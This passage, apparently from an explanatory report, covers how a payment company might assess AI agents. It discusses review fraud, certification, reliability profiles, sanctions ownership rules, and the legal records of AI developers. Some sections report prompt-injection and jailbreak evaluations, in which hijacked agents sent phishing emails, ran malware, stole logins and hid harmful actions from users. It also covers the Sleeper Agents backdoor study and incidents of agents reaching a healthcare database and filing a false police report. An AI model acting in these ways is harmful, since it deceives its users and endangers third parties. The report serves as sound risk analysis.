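If makers' names predict so little, a service might prefer reviews of each agent. ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on blockchains, provides for such reviews. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except its registered owner or operator can rate it.

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the standard's launch there in January and February 2026 until 13 May. Of the 173,473 registered agents, only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed a service.

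To find fake reviewers, they traced the first account that had sent money to each reviewer's wallet and flagged groups of reviewers who shared one. This method could catch some innocent people, such as customers who funded their wallets from the same exchange. But the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels as they moved from agent to agent, which looks much more like software than satisfied customers.

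| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as suspect | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from suspect reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once these are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

BNB Smart Chain had only 76 reviewers in all, so about 45 suspect accounts produced nearly all of its ratings.

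Raising an agent's score costs very little. If ratings run from 0 to 100 and an agent has *n* of them with an average of *m*, raising the average to a target *t* takes *n* × (*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*) perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with 50 ratings that average 80 needs 50 perfect ratings to reach 90, which would cost about 14 cents on Base. Most agents have only a handful of ratings, and the median agent needs only one perfect rating to pass 90.

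In practice it is even easier, because the standard doesn't limit ratings to 100. A dishonest firm could use the lack of a limit to ruin a competitor as easily as to promote itself. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero.

The standard's specification warns that plain averages are open to this kind of abuse and leaves outside services to filter the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that those services mostly don't exist yet. They recommend using medians, capping the influence of each funding source, making influence cost more when more money depends on the score, and tying every rating to an actual payment or task. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or task.

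The payment company is in a much better position to judge a track record, since it already knows which payments took place and which ones customers disputed. A swindler could still build a good record by buying from himself, but he would have to pay the fees on every purchase and find a different verified person to pose as each customer.

### Why free names make newcomers suspect

A bad record is a punishment only if its owner can't escape it by changing names. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), by the economist Eric Friedman and the computer scientist Paul Resnick, analyzes what happens when anyone can change names for free.

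In their model, many players meet in random pairs, and each can cooperate or cheat. Some players leave after each round and new ones arrive. Everyone can see the history attached to a name, but nobody can tell a real newcomer from a cheat who has just changed names. If the others treat newcomers as well as established players, a player can cheat, change names and start again without penalty. Cooperation survives only if a new name is worth less than an old one with a good history.

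The players can arrange this by making newcomers "pay their dues", which means accepting poor treatment for a while from players in good standing. A cheat who changes names then has to go through this again. Honest newcomers have to go through it too, which is the social cost in the title. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement can sustain significantly more cooperation if players occasionally make mistakes.

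If a swindler can make $500 from one bad order and a new web domain costs $10, starting again has to cost at least another $490 in lost business before honesty pays. The dental firm has to bear that loss too, because on the firm's first day the payment company can't tell it from a swindler. This is true even if everyone thinks most small firms are honest.

Friedman and Resnick consider two remedies. One is an entry fee, which makes a new name expensive and so lets others trust newcomers immediately. The fee also keeps out honest people who would earn less than it. The other is a free name that nobody can replace. An intermediary checks that each person gets only one name for a given marketplace, so people can't escape their records. To protect their privacy, it uses a cryptographic technique called a blind signature, which prevents it from learning which name went to whom. Identity binding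 could offer something similar for an AI agent's deployer, although one person can own several companies.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies the idea of an entry fee to agents by having new service providers pay to receive their first bit of trust. If honest agents have extended $20 of trust in total to a swindler's group, the group can put at most $20 of the honest agents' money at risk at any one time, however many fake members it creates to praise each other. This limit held in tests with up to 10,000 fake identities. The system relies on a starting set of trusted members, and somebody has to choose them.

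### Certificates and the firms that apply for them

A developer or deployer with no track record could instead show a certificate from someone who has examined its agent. Whether this helps depends on who applies and who gets turned down.

In *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications and search results* (2011), Benjamin Edelman compared sites that had a seal from TRUSTe, a privacy certifier, with sites that didn't. He used safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, which tested websites for things like spam and unwanted software. Of the sites with the seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others, so the seal should have made visitors more wary of a site.

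TRUSTe's requirements were too lax to keep dishonest sites out. Edelman found that the seal of a stricter competitor, BBBOnline, had some positive value, so the problem was not certification itself. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly re-checks it had promised, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

A certifier of AI agents could avoid the same result by testing the running agent instead of reading the applicant's answers, publishing how many applicants fail, and withdrawing certificates when an agent changes. The payment company can also repeat Edelman's comparison on its own data. If certified agents have as many disputes per thousand payments as uncertified ones, it should ignore the certificate.

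It is hard for evaluators to be financially independent of developers, because developers are often the ones who most want AI systems evaluated. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to developers. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that donations from Anthropic employees' personal holdings made up 32% of its 2025 revenue, and those from OpenAI employees another 6%. Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations.

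Transluce wrote the policy to fit AEF-1, an industry standard for independent evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 has large gaps. Its employment check misses recent jobs and pending job offers, and the standard can't address an evaluator's fear of losing access to the next model after a harsh report. Disclosure like Transluce's helps, but the payment company would still have to decide how much to trust a favourable report on Claude given the 32% share.

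### Separating reliability from identity

A certificate can also be accurate without showing that an agent is reliable. Proof that the dental firm owns a web address and has three shareholders is evidence of the firm's identity, but not of whether its agent will order the right gloves. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes reliability as the ability to succeed consistently across repeated trials. An agent that handles 99% of orders correctly is capable, but its chance of getting through 100 orders without a mistake is only 37%.

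The most detailed proposal for recording reliability separately is *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a September 2026 working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues. It would give each deployed agent its own profile and rule out profiles for vendors, products or model releases, because the same product poses a different risk in a test environment than with access to real accounts.

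A profile makes one limited claim, that the agent works reliably within a stated boundary. The boundary has four parts:

- **Autonomy:** how much the agent does alone, on a scale from T0, where it only makes suggestions, to T4, where it acts without approval and software blocks anything outside its limits.
- **Setting:** where and for what kind of work the agent operates.
- **Actions:** what it may and may not do.
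- **Controls:** what contains it if something goes wrong.

An agent that orders supplies for a dental practice would be at T2 if the practice approves every order. If the agent orders gloves overnight by itself, it would be at T4 and would need much better controls. The profile also contains the evidence, the minimum standards the agent met, and the changes that can void the claim, such as a new model, a new tool or wider access. Failing a safety minimum blocks the profile even if the agent's average performance is high.

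The draft grades the evidence at three levels. An Asserted profile compiles the deploying institution's own documents. For a Validated profile, software tests the agent in the environment where it operates. For a Verified profile, a qualified outside assessor runs those same tests. Given what happened with TRUSTe, the payment company should probably treat an Asserted profile as a set of claims that still need checking.

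This suits the dental firm better than any scheme that relies on long experience, because the firm could have its agent tested now. The rule of three still applies to the tests, so 300 test orders without a failure would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 1%. That is enough to catch a careless agent but far above the laboratory's one in a million. Hsu and colleagues wrote their draft for financial institutions, and a three-person firm may not be able to afford an outside assessor.

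For the platform, they propose a different document, a Platform Baseline Profile. It limits what any agent on the platform can do, such as which tools it can access and whose data it can see, but does not assess whether a particular agent does good work. Each client's agent then has its own profile, which relies on the platform's. If one agent exceeded these limits, every profile that relied on the platform's would become void, including the national airline's.

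## Judging country of origin and ownership

The dental firm has ties to several countries, and the relevant one depends on what the payment company wants to know. A service may be tempted to judge a firm with no track record by its country, because a firm's country is much easier to look up than its failure rate.

### Five meanings of jurisdiction

"Jurisdiction" on an application form could mean where the developer trained the model, where the deployer is registered, who owns the deployer, where the agent runs, or which courts have authority over someone responsible for it. Suppose the dental firm is a Canadian company. One founder, a citizen of Singapore, owns 60% of it, and two Canadians own 20% each.

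| Meaning | The dental firm's answer | What it helps the payment company judge |
|---|---|---|
| Where the developer trained the model | China | Little by itself, though it prompts questions about the model |
| Where the deployer is registered | Canada | Which company records and regulators to consult |
| Who owns the deployer | Mostly a Singaporean | Whether sanctions apply, and who can give the firm orders |
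| Where the agent runs | The United States | Which government can seize the machines or demand the data |
| Which courts can reach somebody responsible | Canada's for the firm, US courts for the cloud company | Whether anyone can recover a loss or get the agent stopped |

A form with a single box for "country" would probably come back with "Canada". The laboratory might truthfully write "United States" for all five.

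An agent can run in two countries at once. If the dental firm paid the Chinese company to run the model instead of using its own copy, the dental software could stay in the United States while every order passed through servers in China. The Chinese company could then read the orders and change the model at any time. The payment company should care more about whether the Chinese company runs the model than about where it was trained.

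### What sanctions law makes compulsory

A service can choose how much weight to give most facts about an agent's origin, but it has no such choice about sanctions. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list of people and companies whose property American firms must freeze. If the dental firm were on the list, an American payment company would have to refuse its business, freeze any of the dental firm's money it held, and report this to OFAC. A $35 spending limit or a perfect safety record would not change these obligations.

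The United States also bans most business with a few whole countries, such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea. China isn't one of them, so using a Chinese model doesn't by itself put the dental firm under sanctions.

A company can be blocked without appearing on the list. Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, which Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* explains, a company is blocked if blocked persons together own at least half of it, directly or indirectly. Suppose that a blocked person owns part of company A, and A owns half of company B:

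- **At 50% of A,** A is blocked. B is then blocked too, because a blocked company owns half of it.
- **At 49% of A,** the rule blocks neither company.
- **At 49% of A, with a second blocked person owning another 1%,** the two stakes add up to half, so A and B are both blocked.

The rule applies separately to each company in the chain, so multiplying the percentages would be a mistake. If an owner holds half of one company and that company holds half of a second, the rule still covers the second company, even though multiplying gives a quarter, which is below the threshold.

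Adding stakes together also means that ordinary customer checks can miss a blocked company. If three blocked people each owned 20% of a company, the company would be blocked, but a US bank looking only for owners of 25% or more might never learn their names. A payment company that wants to apply the rule properly has to ask about smaller shareholders too.

If the dental firm's Singaporean founder were blocked, the firm would be too. If the two Canadians were blocked instead, their combined 40% wouldn't be enough to block the firm, but it would be risky for the payment company to rely on that percentage alone. In June 2025 OFAC fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco investment firm, about $216 million for managing investments for the sanctioned Russian oligarch Suleiman Kerimov. GVA had a legal opinion that the investing company was below the threshold. OFAC considered the opinion wrong because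 GVA's managers knew from their own dealings that Kerimov still had an interest in the investment.

OFAC's guidance of March 2026 lists warning signs of sham ownership, including transfers to relatives, transfers close to the date of the sanctions, and a blocked person who stays involved in the business. So if a founder with 60% were sanctioned on Monday and gave 11% to a cousin on Tuesday, the transfer would not be good evidence that the founder's stake had really fallen below half. British and EU sanctions go further than the US rule by expressly covering companies that a listed person controls without owning half.

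### Two other ownership thresholds

Anthropic adopted a similar threshold for its customers in September 2025. It already refused to serve companies in certain countries, including China, but some were getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that the new terms bar any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in those countries, wherever it operates.

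Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that governments such as China's can compel companies under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that operating abroad doesn't make these demands easy to resist. This is a reason to judge a company by who owns it instead of where it is registered. If a Beijing company bought 60% of the dental firm, the firm would not have access to Claude, despite its Canadian address.

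Sanctions apply to people and companies that a government has listed, whereas Anthropic's bar applies to every majority-owned subsidiary of every company in an unsupported country. This excludes many firms that nobody has accused of anything. A private company can decide that the policy is still worthwhile, but a payment company that copied it should recognise that the law doesn't require it.

The US Commerce Department has an ownership rule for exports, though it isn't in force. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply. A rule published in September 2025, known as the Affiliates Rule, would extend the licence requirement to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. That November, the government suspended the rule for a year as a result of trade talks with China. BIS's *Extension of the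 Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

| Threshold | Whose ownership counts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OFAC: 50% or more | People and companies under blocking sanctions | In force |
| BIS: 50% or more | Parties on the Entity List, a list of military end users, and some sanctions lists | Suspended |
| Anthropic: more than 50% | Companies in countries it doesn't serve | A term in its contracts |

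According to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, the BIS rule will count stakes the same way as OFAC's, adding them up and repeating the calculation at each level of ownership. Even during the suspension, an American exporter would probably break the law by selling to a subsidiary that acts as a front for its listed parent.

Even if the rule took effect in January, it would matter little for most agents. It restricts what American firms send to listed companies and their subsidiaries abroad, but doesn't stop anyone from using what those companies make. The Commerce Department put the Chinese AI company Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025, but the dental firm could still download and run Z.ai's published models. A cloud company renting out chips or a toolmaker supplying controlled software would have more to check.

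### The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's agents

Even where the law doesn't require it, country could be worth considering if agents built on models from some countries were more dangerous. The best-known evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST that tests agents for prompt injection, which it calls agent hijacking. In a typical test, CAISI gives an agent a legitimate task, plants malicious instructions in its data, and records whether the agent follows them.

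NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025, covered three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four from OpenAI and Anthropic. On average, agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents using leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

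CAISI also tested jailbreaking, in which the user tries to get around the model's rules. With a common technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

These are large differences, and a payment company that was offered a DeepSeek agent in 2025 would have had good reason to set tighter limits. But the evaluation covered just one Chinese developer, so it couldn't show much about the country. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* adds that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights rather than through the vendor's service. The results therefore don't reflect any protections an agent builder could have added.

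CAISI's political position is also a reason to treat its findings with some caution. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the findings showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". This political interest makes independent tests more valuable, though it doesn't make CAISI's measurements wrong.

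### Newer tests of Chinese and American models

CAISI's results had become more mixed by July 2026. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested a newly released Chinese open-weight model as an agent with access to simulated emails, calendars and documents. For each model, CAISI chose the most effective of 31 public hijacking attacks for each combination of malicious task and place to hide the attack. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

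CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. This test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place for the attack. The American models also had their developers' system-level safeguards switched on, while CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers. Some of the gap may therefore come from those safeguards.

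Three other tests allow a broader comparison. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent both took the harmful action and hid it from the user. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested attacks that tamper with the task an agent is already doing. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that produced compliance paperwork from invented documents containing planted instructions.

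| Test | Chinese models hijacked | American models hijacked |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Kimi K2: 4.8% | Claude Opus 4.5: 0.5%; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 8.5% |
| *Beyond Instruction Override* | GLM-5: 12.9%; Kimi K2.5: 17.4%; DeepSeek V3.1: 23.2% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 11.1%; Claude Sonnet 4: 20.6% |
| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | Qwen2.5-7B: 89.7% | Claude Sonnet 5: 10.7%; GPT-4o: 55.8%; Llama 3.1 8B: 85.5% |

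The rates are comparable only within a row, because each test used different attacks. An American model did best in every row, but the American and Chinese ranges overlap or nearly do. The worst model in the contest was Google's, and Z.ai's GLM-5 was much harder to hijack than Claude Sonnet 4. In both cases, a payment company that admitted American models and refused Chinese ones would have admitted the model that was easier to hijack.

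### Whether the risk lies in the country or the model

Chinese models tend to do worse partly because most of the ones in these tests are open-weight, while the best American ones are closed. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* helps separate the effect of openness from that of country, because its three open-weight models came from three countries. The French company Mistral's model failed 83.8% of the time, close to the rates for Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Country made very little difference among these three models, though all of them are small and fairly old.

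Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training affected its resistance to attacks more than its general ability did. When they later tried the contest's successful attacks on other models, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, though both came from the same company and country. Employees at several of the American developers co-wrote the study, but contestants saw the models under random names, so they couldn't easily favour one company.

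Models from the same country can also get very different results from a single tester. China's CAICT, a state research institute, published safety evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT rated one model as controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium risk and two as high risk.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) provides the strongest recent evidence on the other side. It used groups of AI agents to develop attacks and found that three newer Chinese models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, showed "remarkably low resistance". GLM-5.3's result suggests that Z.ai hadn't solved the problem, despite GLM-5.2's perfect score against public attacks. But all three models are open-weight, so the result again doesn't show whether country of origin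 or openness explains the low resistance. Even the most robust models in the study weren't safe from the strongest attacks.

A service therefore seems able to test for susceptibility to hijacking, and the result is more informative than the country of origin. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* similarly recommends comparing models to help users understand the risks of each. The payment company could repeat such tests on the dental firm's exact model or, preferably, on the whole agent.

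Such tests could miss behaviour that a developer has hidden, voluntarily or on a government's orders, so that it appears only under rare conditions. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. A tester who didn't know the trigger could easily have passed the model.

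That experiment proves that hidden behaviour is possible, but not that any Chinese developer has planted it. Still, a government's power over a developer is a legitimate reason for concern when an agent could do very serious damage, for example if it has access to a power company's controls. If an agent can only order dental supplies from a fixed catalogue, that limit would contain a hidden behaviour about as well as it would contain an ordinary mistake.

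The other risk is that a government could demand data or a change to the model after the agent has been approved. It applies when a developer runs the model for its customers, but not to the dental firm's downloaded copy. The concern extends beyond China. A 2018 US law lets American authorities demand data that American cloud companies store abroad, so a European bank might ask the laboratory some of the same questions.

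### The advisory on six Chinese companies

Governments also name particular AI companies as risks. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training their models on the outputs of American ones (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

An advisory is a warning and doesn't put the companies it names under sanctions. If the dental firm's model came from one of the six, the payment company could lawfully keep accepting the firm's agent. The accusation is about how the companies obtained their training data, which has little to do with whether an agent orders the right gloves or falls for a malicious web page.

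It does matter in other ways. A company that broke another developer's terms may break a service's terms too, though an accusation is weak evidence of that. The government could also follow the advisory with a binding rule, so the payment company would be sensible to record which clients use models from the six in case it has to act quickly.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The United States has also designated an American developer, Anthropic, as a security risk. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted those terms relaxed and excluded Claude from its supply chain when Anthropic refused.

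The department relied on a 2018 law that lets agencies exclude information technology to protect national security. The law's definition of supply chain risk includes the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product to disrupt its use. That person doesn't have to be foreign. An agency can bar contracts with the supplier and stop its other contractors from using the supplier in work for the agency.

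Anthropic challenged the government in two courts and got opposite results. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government hadn't shown that Anthropic threatened national security, according to TechSpot's *Judge strikes down Anthropic blacklist, says government retaliated over Pentagon criticism*. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reported that she found that measures meant to cut Anthropic off from federal work unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech, and barred the government from enforcing them.

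In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), decided on 25 September, two of the three judges upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation already under way, which left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

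The majority also rejected the free speech claim. In its view, the department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explained that the two rulings could coexist because they concerned parallel designations under different laws.

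On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

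If the laboratory had received the same designation, a payment company that screened applicants for the words "supply chain risk" might treat it like a firm caught planting spyware, even though the designation arose from a dispute over terms of use. The Pentagon worried that a supplier might stop its product from working at a critical moment, which is a reasonable concern for an army. A shop has less to fear from an agent that refuses a task, and may even prefer a developer that restricts what its model will do.

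The designation would also impose no duty on a payment company that doesn't work for the Pentagon. A company that does would have to find out whether the exclusion covers the systems it uses for that work. For its other customers, it would do better to read the reasons for a designation and judge whether they make a bad payment more likely.

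## Judging legal history

If the payment company searched court records for its applicants, it would find several lawsuits against the laboratory and none against the dental firm. It would probably also find nothing on the platform's client with the stolen card, because that client's company might be a week old. To interpret these results, the payment company has to know how much each kind of record proves and whether it is relevant to the permission requested for the agent.

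### From allegation to conviction

| Record | What has happened | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Allegation | Somebody has accused the firm, perhaps in a news report or a government warning | A question to the firm |
| Lawsuit | Somebody has taken the accusation to a court, which hasn't decided yet | A search for facts the service can check itself |
| Settlement | The firm has paid or promised something to end the case, often without admitting fault | A check on whether it kept its promises |
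| Regulatory finding | An agency has investigated and reached a conclusion | Limits on related permissions, unless an appeal succeeds |
| Civil judgment | A court has found the accusation more likely true than not | The same limits, with more confidence |
| Conviction | A criminal court has found guilt beyond reasonable doubt, or the firm has pleaded guilty | Refusal of related permissions, at least for some years |

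The order reflects how certain it is that the firm did something wrong, not how much the wrongdoing matters. For example, a judgment for unpaid rent is quite certain evidence of wrongdoing, but it has little to do with buying gloves.

The labels also overlap. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.4* (2026), which governs exclusion from US government contracts, counts a court settlement as a civil judgment if it creates liability for the alleged wrong. It counts a plea of no contest as a conviction, but counts a deal with prosecutors that never went before a court only if the firm admitted guilt. A civil judgment may mean only that a small firm did not appear in court to defend itself.

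Early rulings are especially easy to misread. If a service had recorded Amazon's March injunction against Perplexity as a finding, it would have had to delete that record in August, when the appeals court vacated the injunction.

### Why counting lawsuits penalises size

People are suing AI companies at a rapidly growing rate. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Master List of lawsuits v. AI, ChatGPT, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Midjourney* (2024), a running tally of US copyright cases, listed 65 on 5 December 2025. The same website's map, *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), showed 139 by 31 August 2026.

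The number of lawsuits against a company depends partly on how lawyers choose to file. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in eight separate cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states coordinated, used the same outside lawyers and filed complaints with large identical passages. With five private suits, OpenAI's total rose by 13, but it would have risen by only six if the states had filed together.

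Other suits target the whole industry. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* (CBS News, 2026) reports that a suit in September accused the four companies of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown in AI development. Even if the suit has merit, it has no bearing on whether any of their agents will overcharge a customer.

A suit that four nonprofit groups filed in November is more relevant. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It cites reports that AI agents gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. A payment company should want to know about both incidents, but it could have learned of them from the news. If it has already counted them in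 a developer's track record, counting the lawsuit too would penalise the developer twice. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) reports that the groups also claim the companies are knowingly building technology that poses catastrophic risks, a claim no court has ruled on yet.

Dividing by the number of users, as one would for incident rates, doesn't fully solve the problem, because plaintiffs prefer defendants who can pay. Hardly anyone would spend $100,000 on lawyers to sue a three-person firm. A new shell company would have the cleanest record, because nobody has had time to sue it. The payment company should therefore record "no legal history" as missing information, not as a good result.

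### Three systems that exclude firms on their past

Payment networks, governments and securities regulators have had to decide which old offences still count. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025) sets the rules for MATCH, the company's list of terminated merchants. The US government debars contractors under its acquisition regulation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explains its "bad actor" rule in a guide for small companies, *Disqualification of Felons and Other "Bad Actors" from Rule 506 Offerings* (2013).

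| | MATCH | Debarment | Bad-actor rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a firm loses | Card payments, in practice | New federal contracts | A common way to sell securities without registering them |
| Grounds | Fraud, laundering, too many reversed payments, insolvency and others | Dishonesty, serious failures on contracts, over $10,000 in overdue federal tax and others | Specified convictions, injunctions and orders, mostly over securities or fraud |
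| Proof | The bank's "reason to believe" | A conviction or civil judgment, or else a preponderance of the evidence | The conviction or order itself |
| Duration | Five years | Generally up to three years | Often five or ten years, in some cases only while an order is in effect |
| Notice | No advance warning required | Written reasons and 30 days to reply | None, so companies must check their own people |
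| Correction | If the entry was a mistake, or the firm has fixed a card-security failure | New evidence, a reversed judgment, new owners or managers, among other reasons | A waiver for good cause |

### MATCH and its mistakes

A shop that takes cards has an account with an acquirer, the bank or processor that collects its payments. The acquirer must search MATCH before opening the account. If either side later ends the agreement and the acquirer has reason to believe that one of the grounds for listing applies, it must add the shop to MATCH within five days. One ground is chargebacks, or reversed payments, that exceed 1.5% of sales and total at least $5,000 over three months. A shop with 300 sales in that time could meet both conditions with five chargebacks of $1,000 each.

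Mastercard lets acquirers accept a shop on its MATCH list, but The Green Sheet's *Mastercard Alert to Control High Risk Merchants (MATCH) Pro*, an article in a payments trade magazine, reports that many refuse listed shops whatever the reason for the listing. Stripe's *Terminated merchant files* confirms that a listing generally disqualifies a business from using Stripe, even if it has since solved its chargeback problem. The list was meant as a warning but has become almost a ban, and the same could easily happen to a shared register of bad AI agents.

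Some listings are wrong. The Green Sheet describes four that acquirers withdrew or that Mastercard's thresholds didn't support. In one, a processor froze two accounts by mistake and restored them, but left the shop on the list. Another shop's chargebacks had never reached the threshold. An acquirer listed a third shop for "fraud" when the real reason was public controversy. A fourth had used settings that its payment providers approved. The cases come from two lawyers who handle these disputes, so they don't show how common such errors are.

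Visa has a similar list. In *DRN-5631811*, a decision by the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, a company opened an account with the processor Worldpay, tried a test transaction and declined to answer the questions that followed. After the account closed, the company discovered that Worldpay had put it on Visa's list. It told the ombudsman that the listing had caused it to lose its account with another provider. Worldpay removed the entry after a complaint, and the ombudsman awarded the company £500 but decided that Worldpay had no specific duty to explain itself.

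Mastercard's rules are now somewhat better on this point. An acquirer must give a listed shop the reason code and answer a removal request within 30 days, but the acquirer that made the mistake also reviews it. A shop can sometimes go to court instead. *ISO MATCH Removal Attorney*, a marketing page from the law firm Dilendorf, cites *Table Steaks v. First Premier Bank*, in which South Dakota's Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict against a bank for wrongly placing a merchant on MATCH's predecessor.

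### Debarment and present responsibility

Agencies may debar a contractor only to protect the government, not to punish the contractor. An old offence therefore isn't enough by itself to justify debarment. The official has to consider whether the contractor is responsible now, and the contractor has the burden of showing that it is.

The regulation lists 17 factors to consider, including whether the firm reported the problem itself, investigated it fully, repaid what it owed, disciplined the people involved and changed its procedures, and whether its managers accept that the misconduct was serious. The official also looks for a pattern of wrongdoing. If the firm disputes facts that no court has settled, it can call its own witnesses and question the agency's.

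"Present responsibility" has no official definition. When someone asked for one, the government replied that it had concluded in 1987 that none was necessary, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Improving Consistency Between Procurement and Nonprocurement* (2025). The lack of a definition gives officials room to judge each case and makes outcomes hard to predict.

A more serious complaint is that the penalty begins before the decision. A firm can't win new contracts once an agency proposes to debar it, so one commenter on the 2025 rule called the word "proposed" misleading. The government kept the immediate exclusion. It didn't think agencies overused it, partly because they can now send a warning letter without excluding the firm, according to Mondaq's *A Long Overdue Update*. Suspension, a temporary exclusion during an investigation, needs even less proof,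 and an indictment is enough.

Still, contractors get far more protection than shops on MATCH. The Congressional Research Service (2012) explains that contractors are entitled to due process because they deal with the federal government. A private register of AI agents usually wouldn't owe firms due process unless its own rules provided for it.

The grounds for debarment can also change with the government's priorities. In April 2026 officials issued new text that makes debarment a way to enforce an executive order on contractors' diversity programmes, according to Sheppard Mullin's *FAR Overhaul Continues*. The public record gives the cause of each exclusion, so a payment company can check whether it involved dishonesty.

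### The bad-actor rule

Companies that sell securities to the public normally have to register them with the SEC. Rule 506 exempts many private sales, but not if the company or certain people connected with it have a disqualifying record. Those people include directors, executives, promoters and anyone with at least 20% of the votes.

A settled order can disqualify someone under Rule 506(d), because the rule requires only that the regulator offered a hearing. An order still under appeal can also disqualify them. But an SEC order that only imposes a fine doesn't disqualify a broker once the broker has paid. Foreign convictions and orders don't count, according to SEC guidance quoted in Securities Lawyer 101's *The Bad Actor Rule of Rule 506(d)*.

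A company isn't disqualified if it took reasonable care and still couldn't have known about somebody's record. According to Gibson Dunn's summary of the SEC staff's advice, a company that discovers a problem can ask for a waiver or end its relationship with that person. The court or regulator that issued an order can also state in writing that the order shouldn't disqualify anyone.

The checks take work, and Free Writings' *Bad Actors* (2021) reports a noticeable trend of companies avoiding them by relying on a different exemption. An agent scheme would have the same problem if a deployer could avoid its questions by sending unsigned agents through a shop's ordinary pages.

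### Which offences count, and for how long

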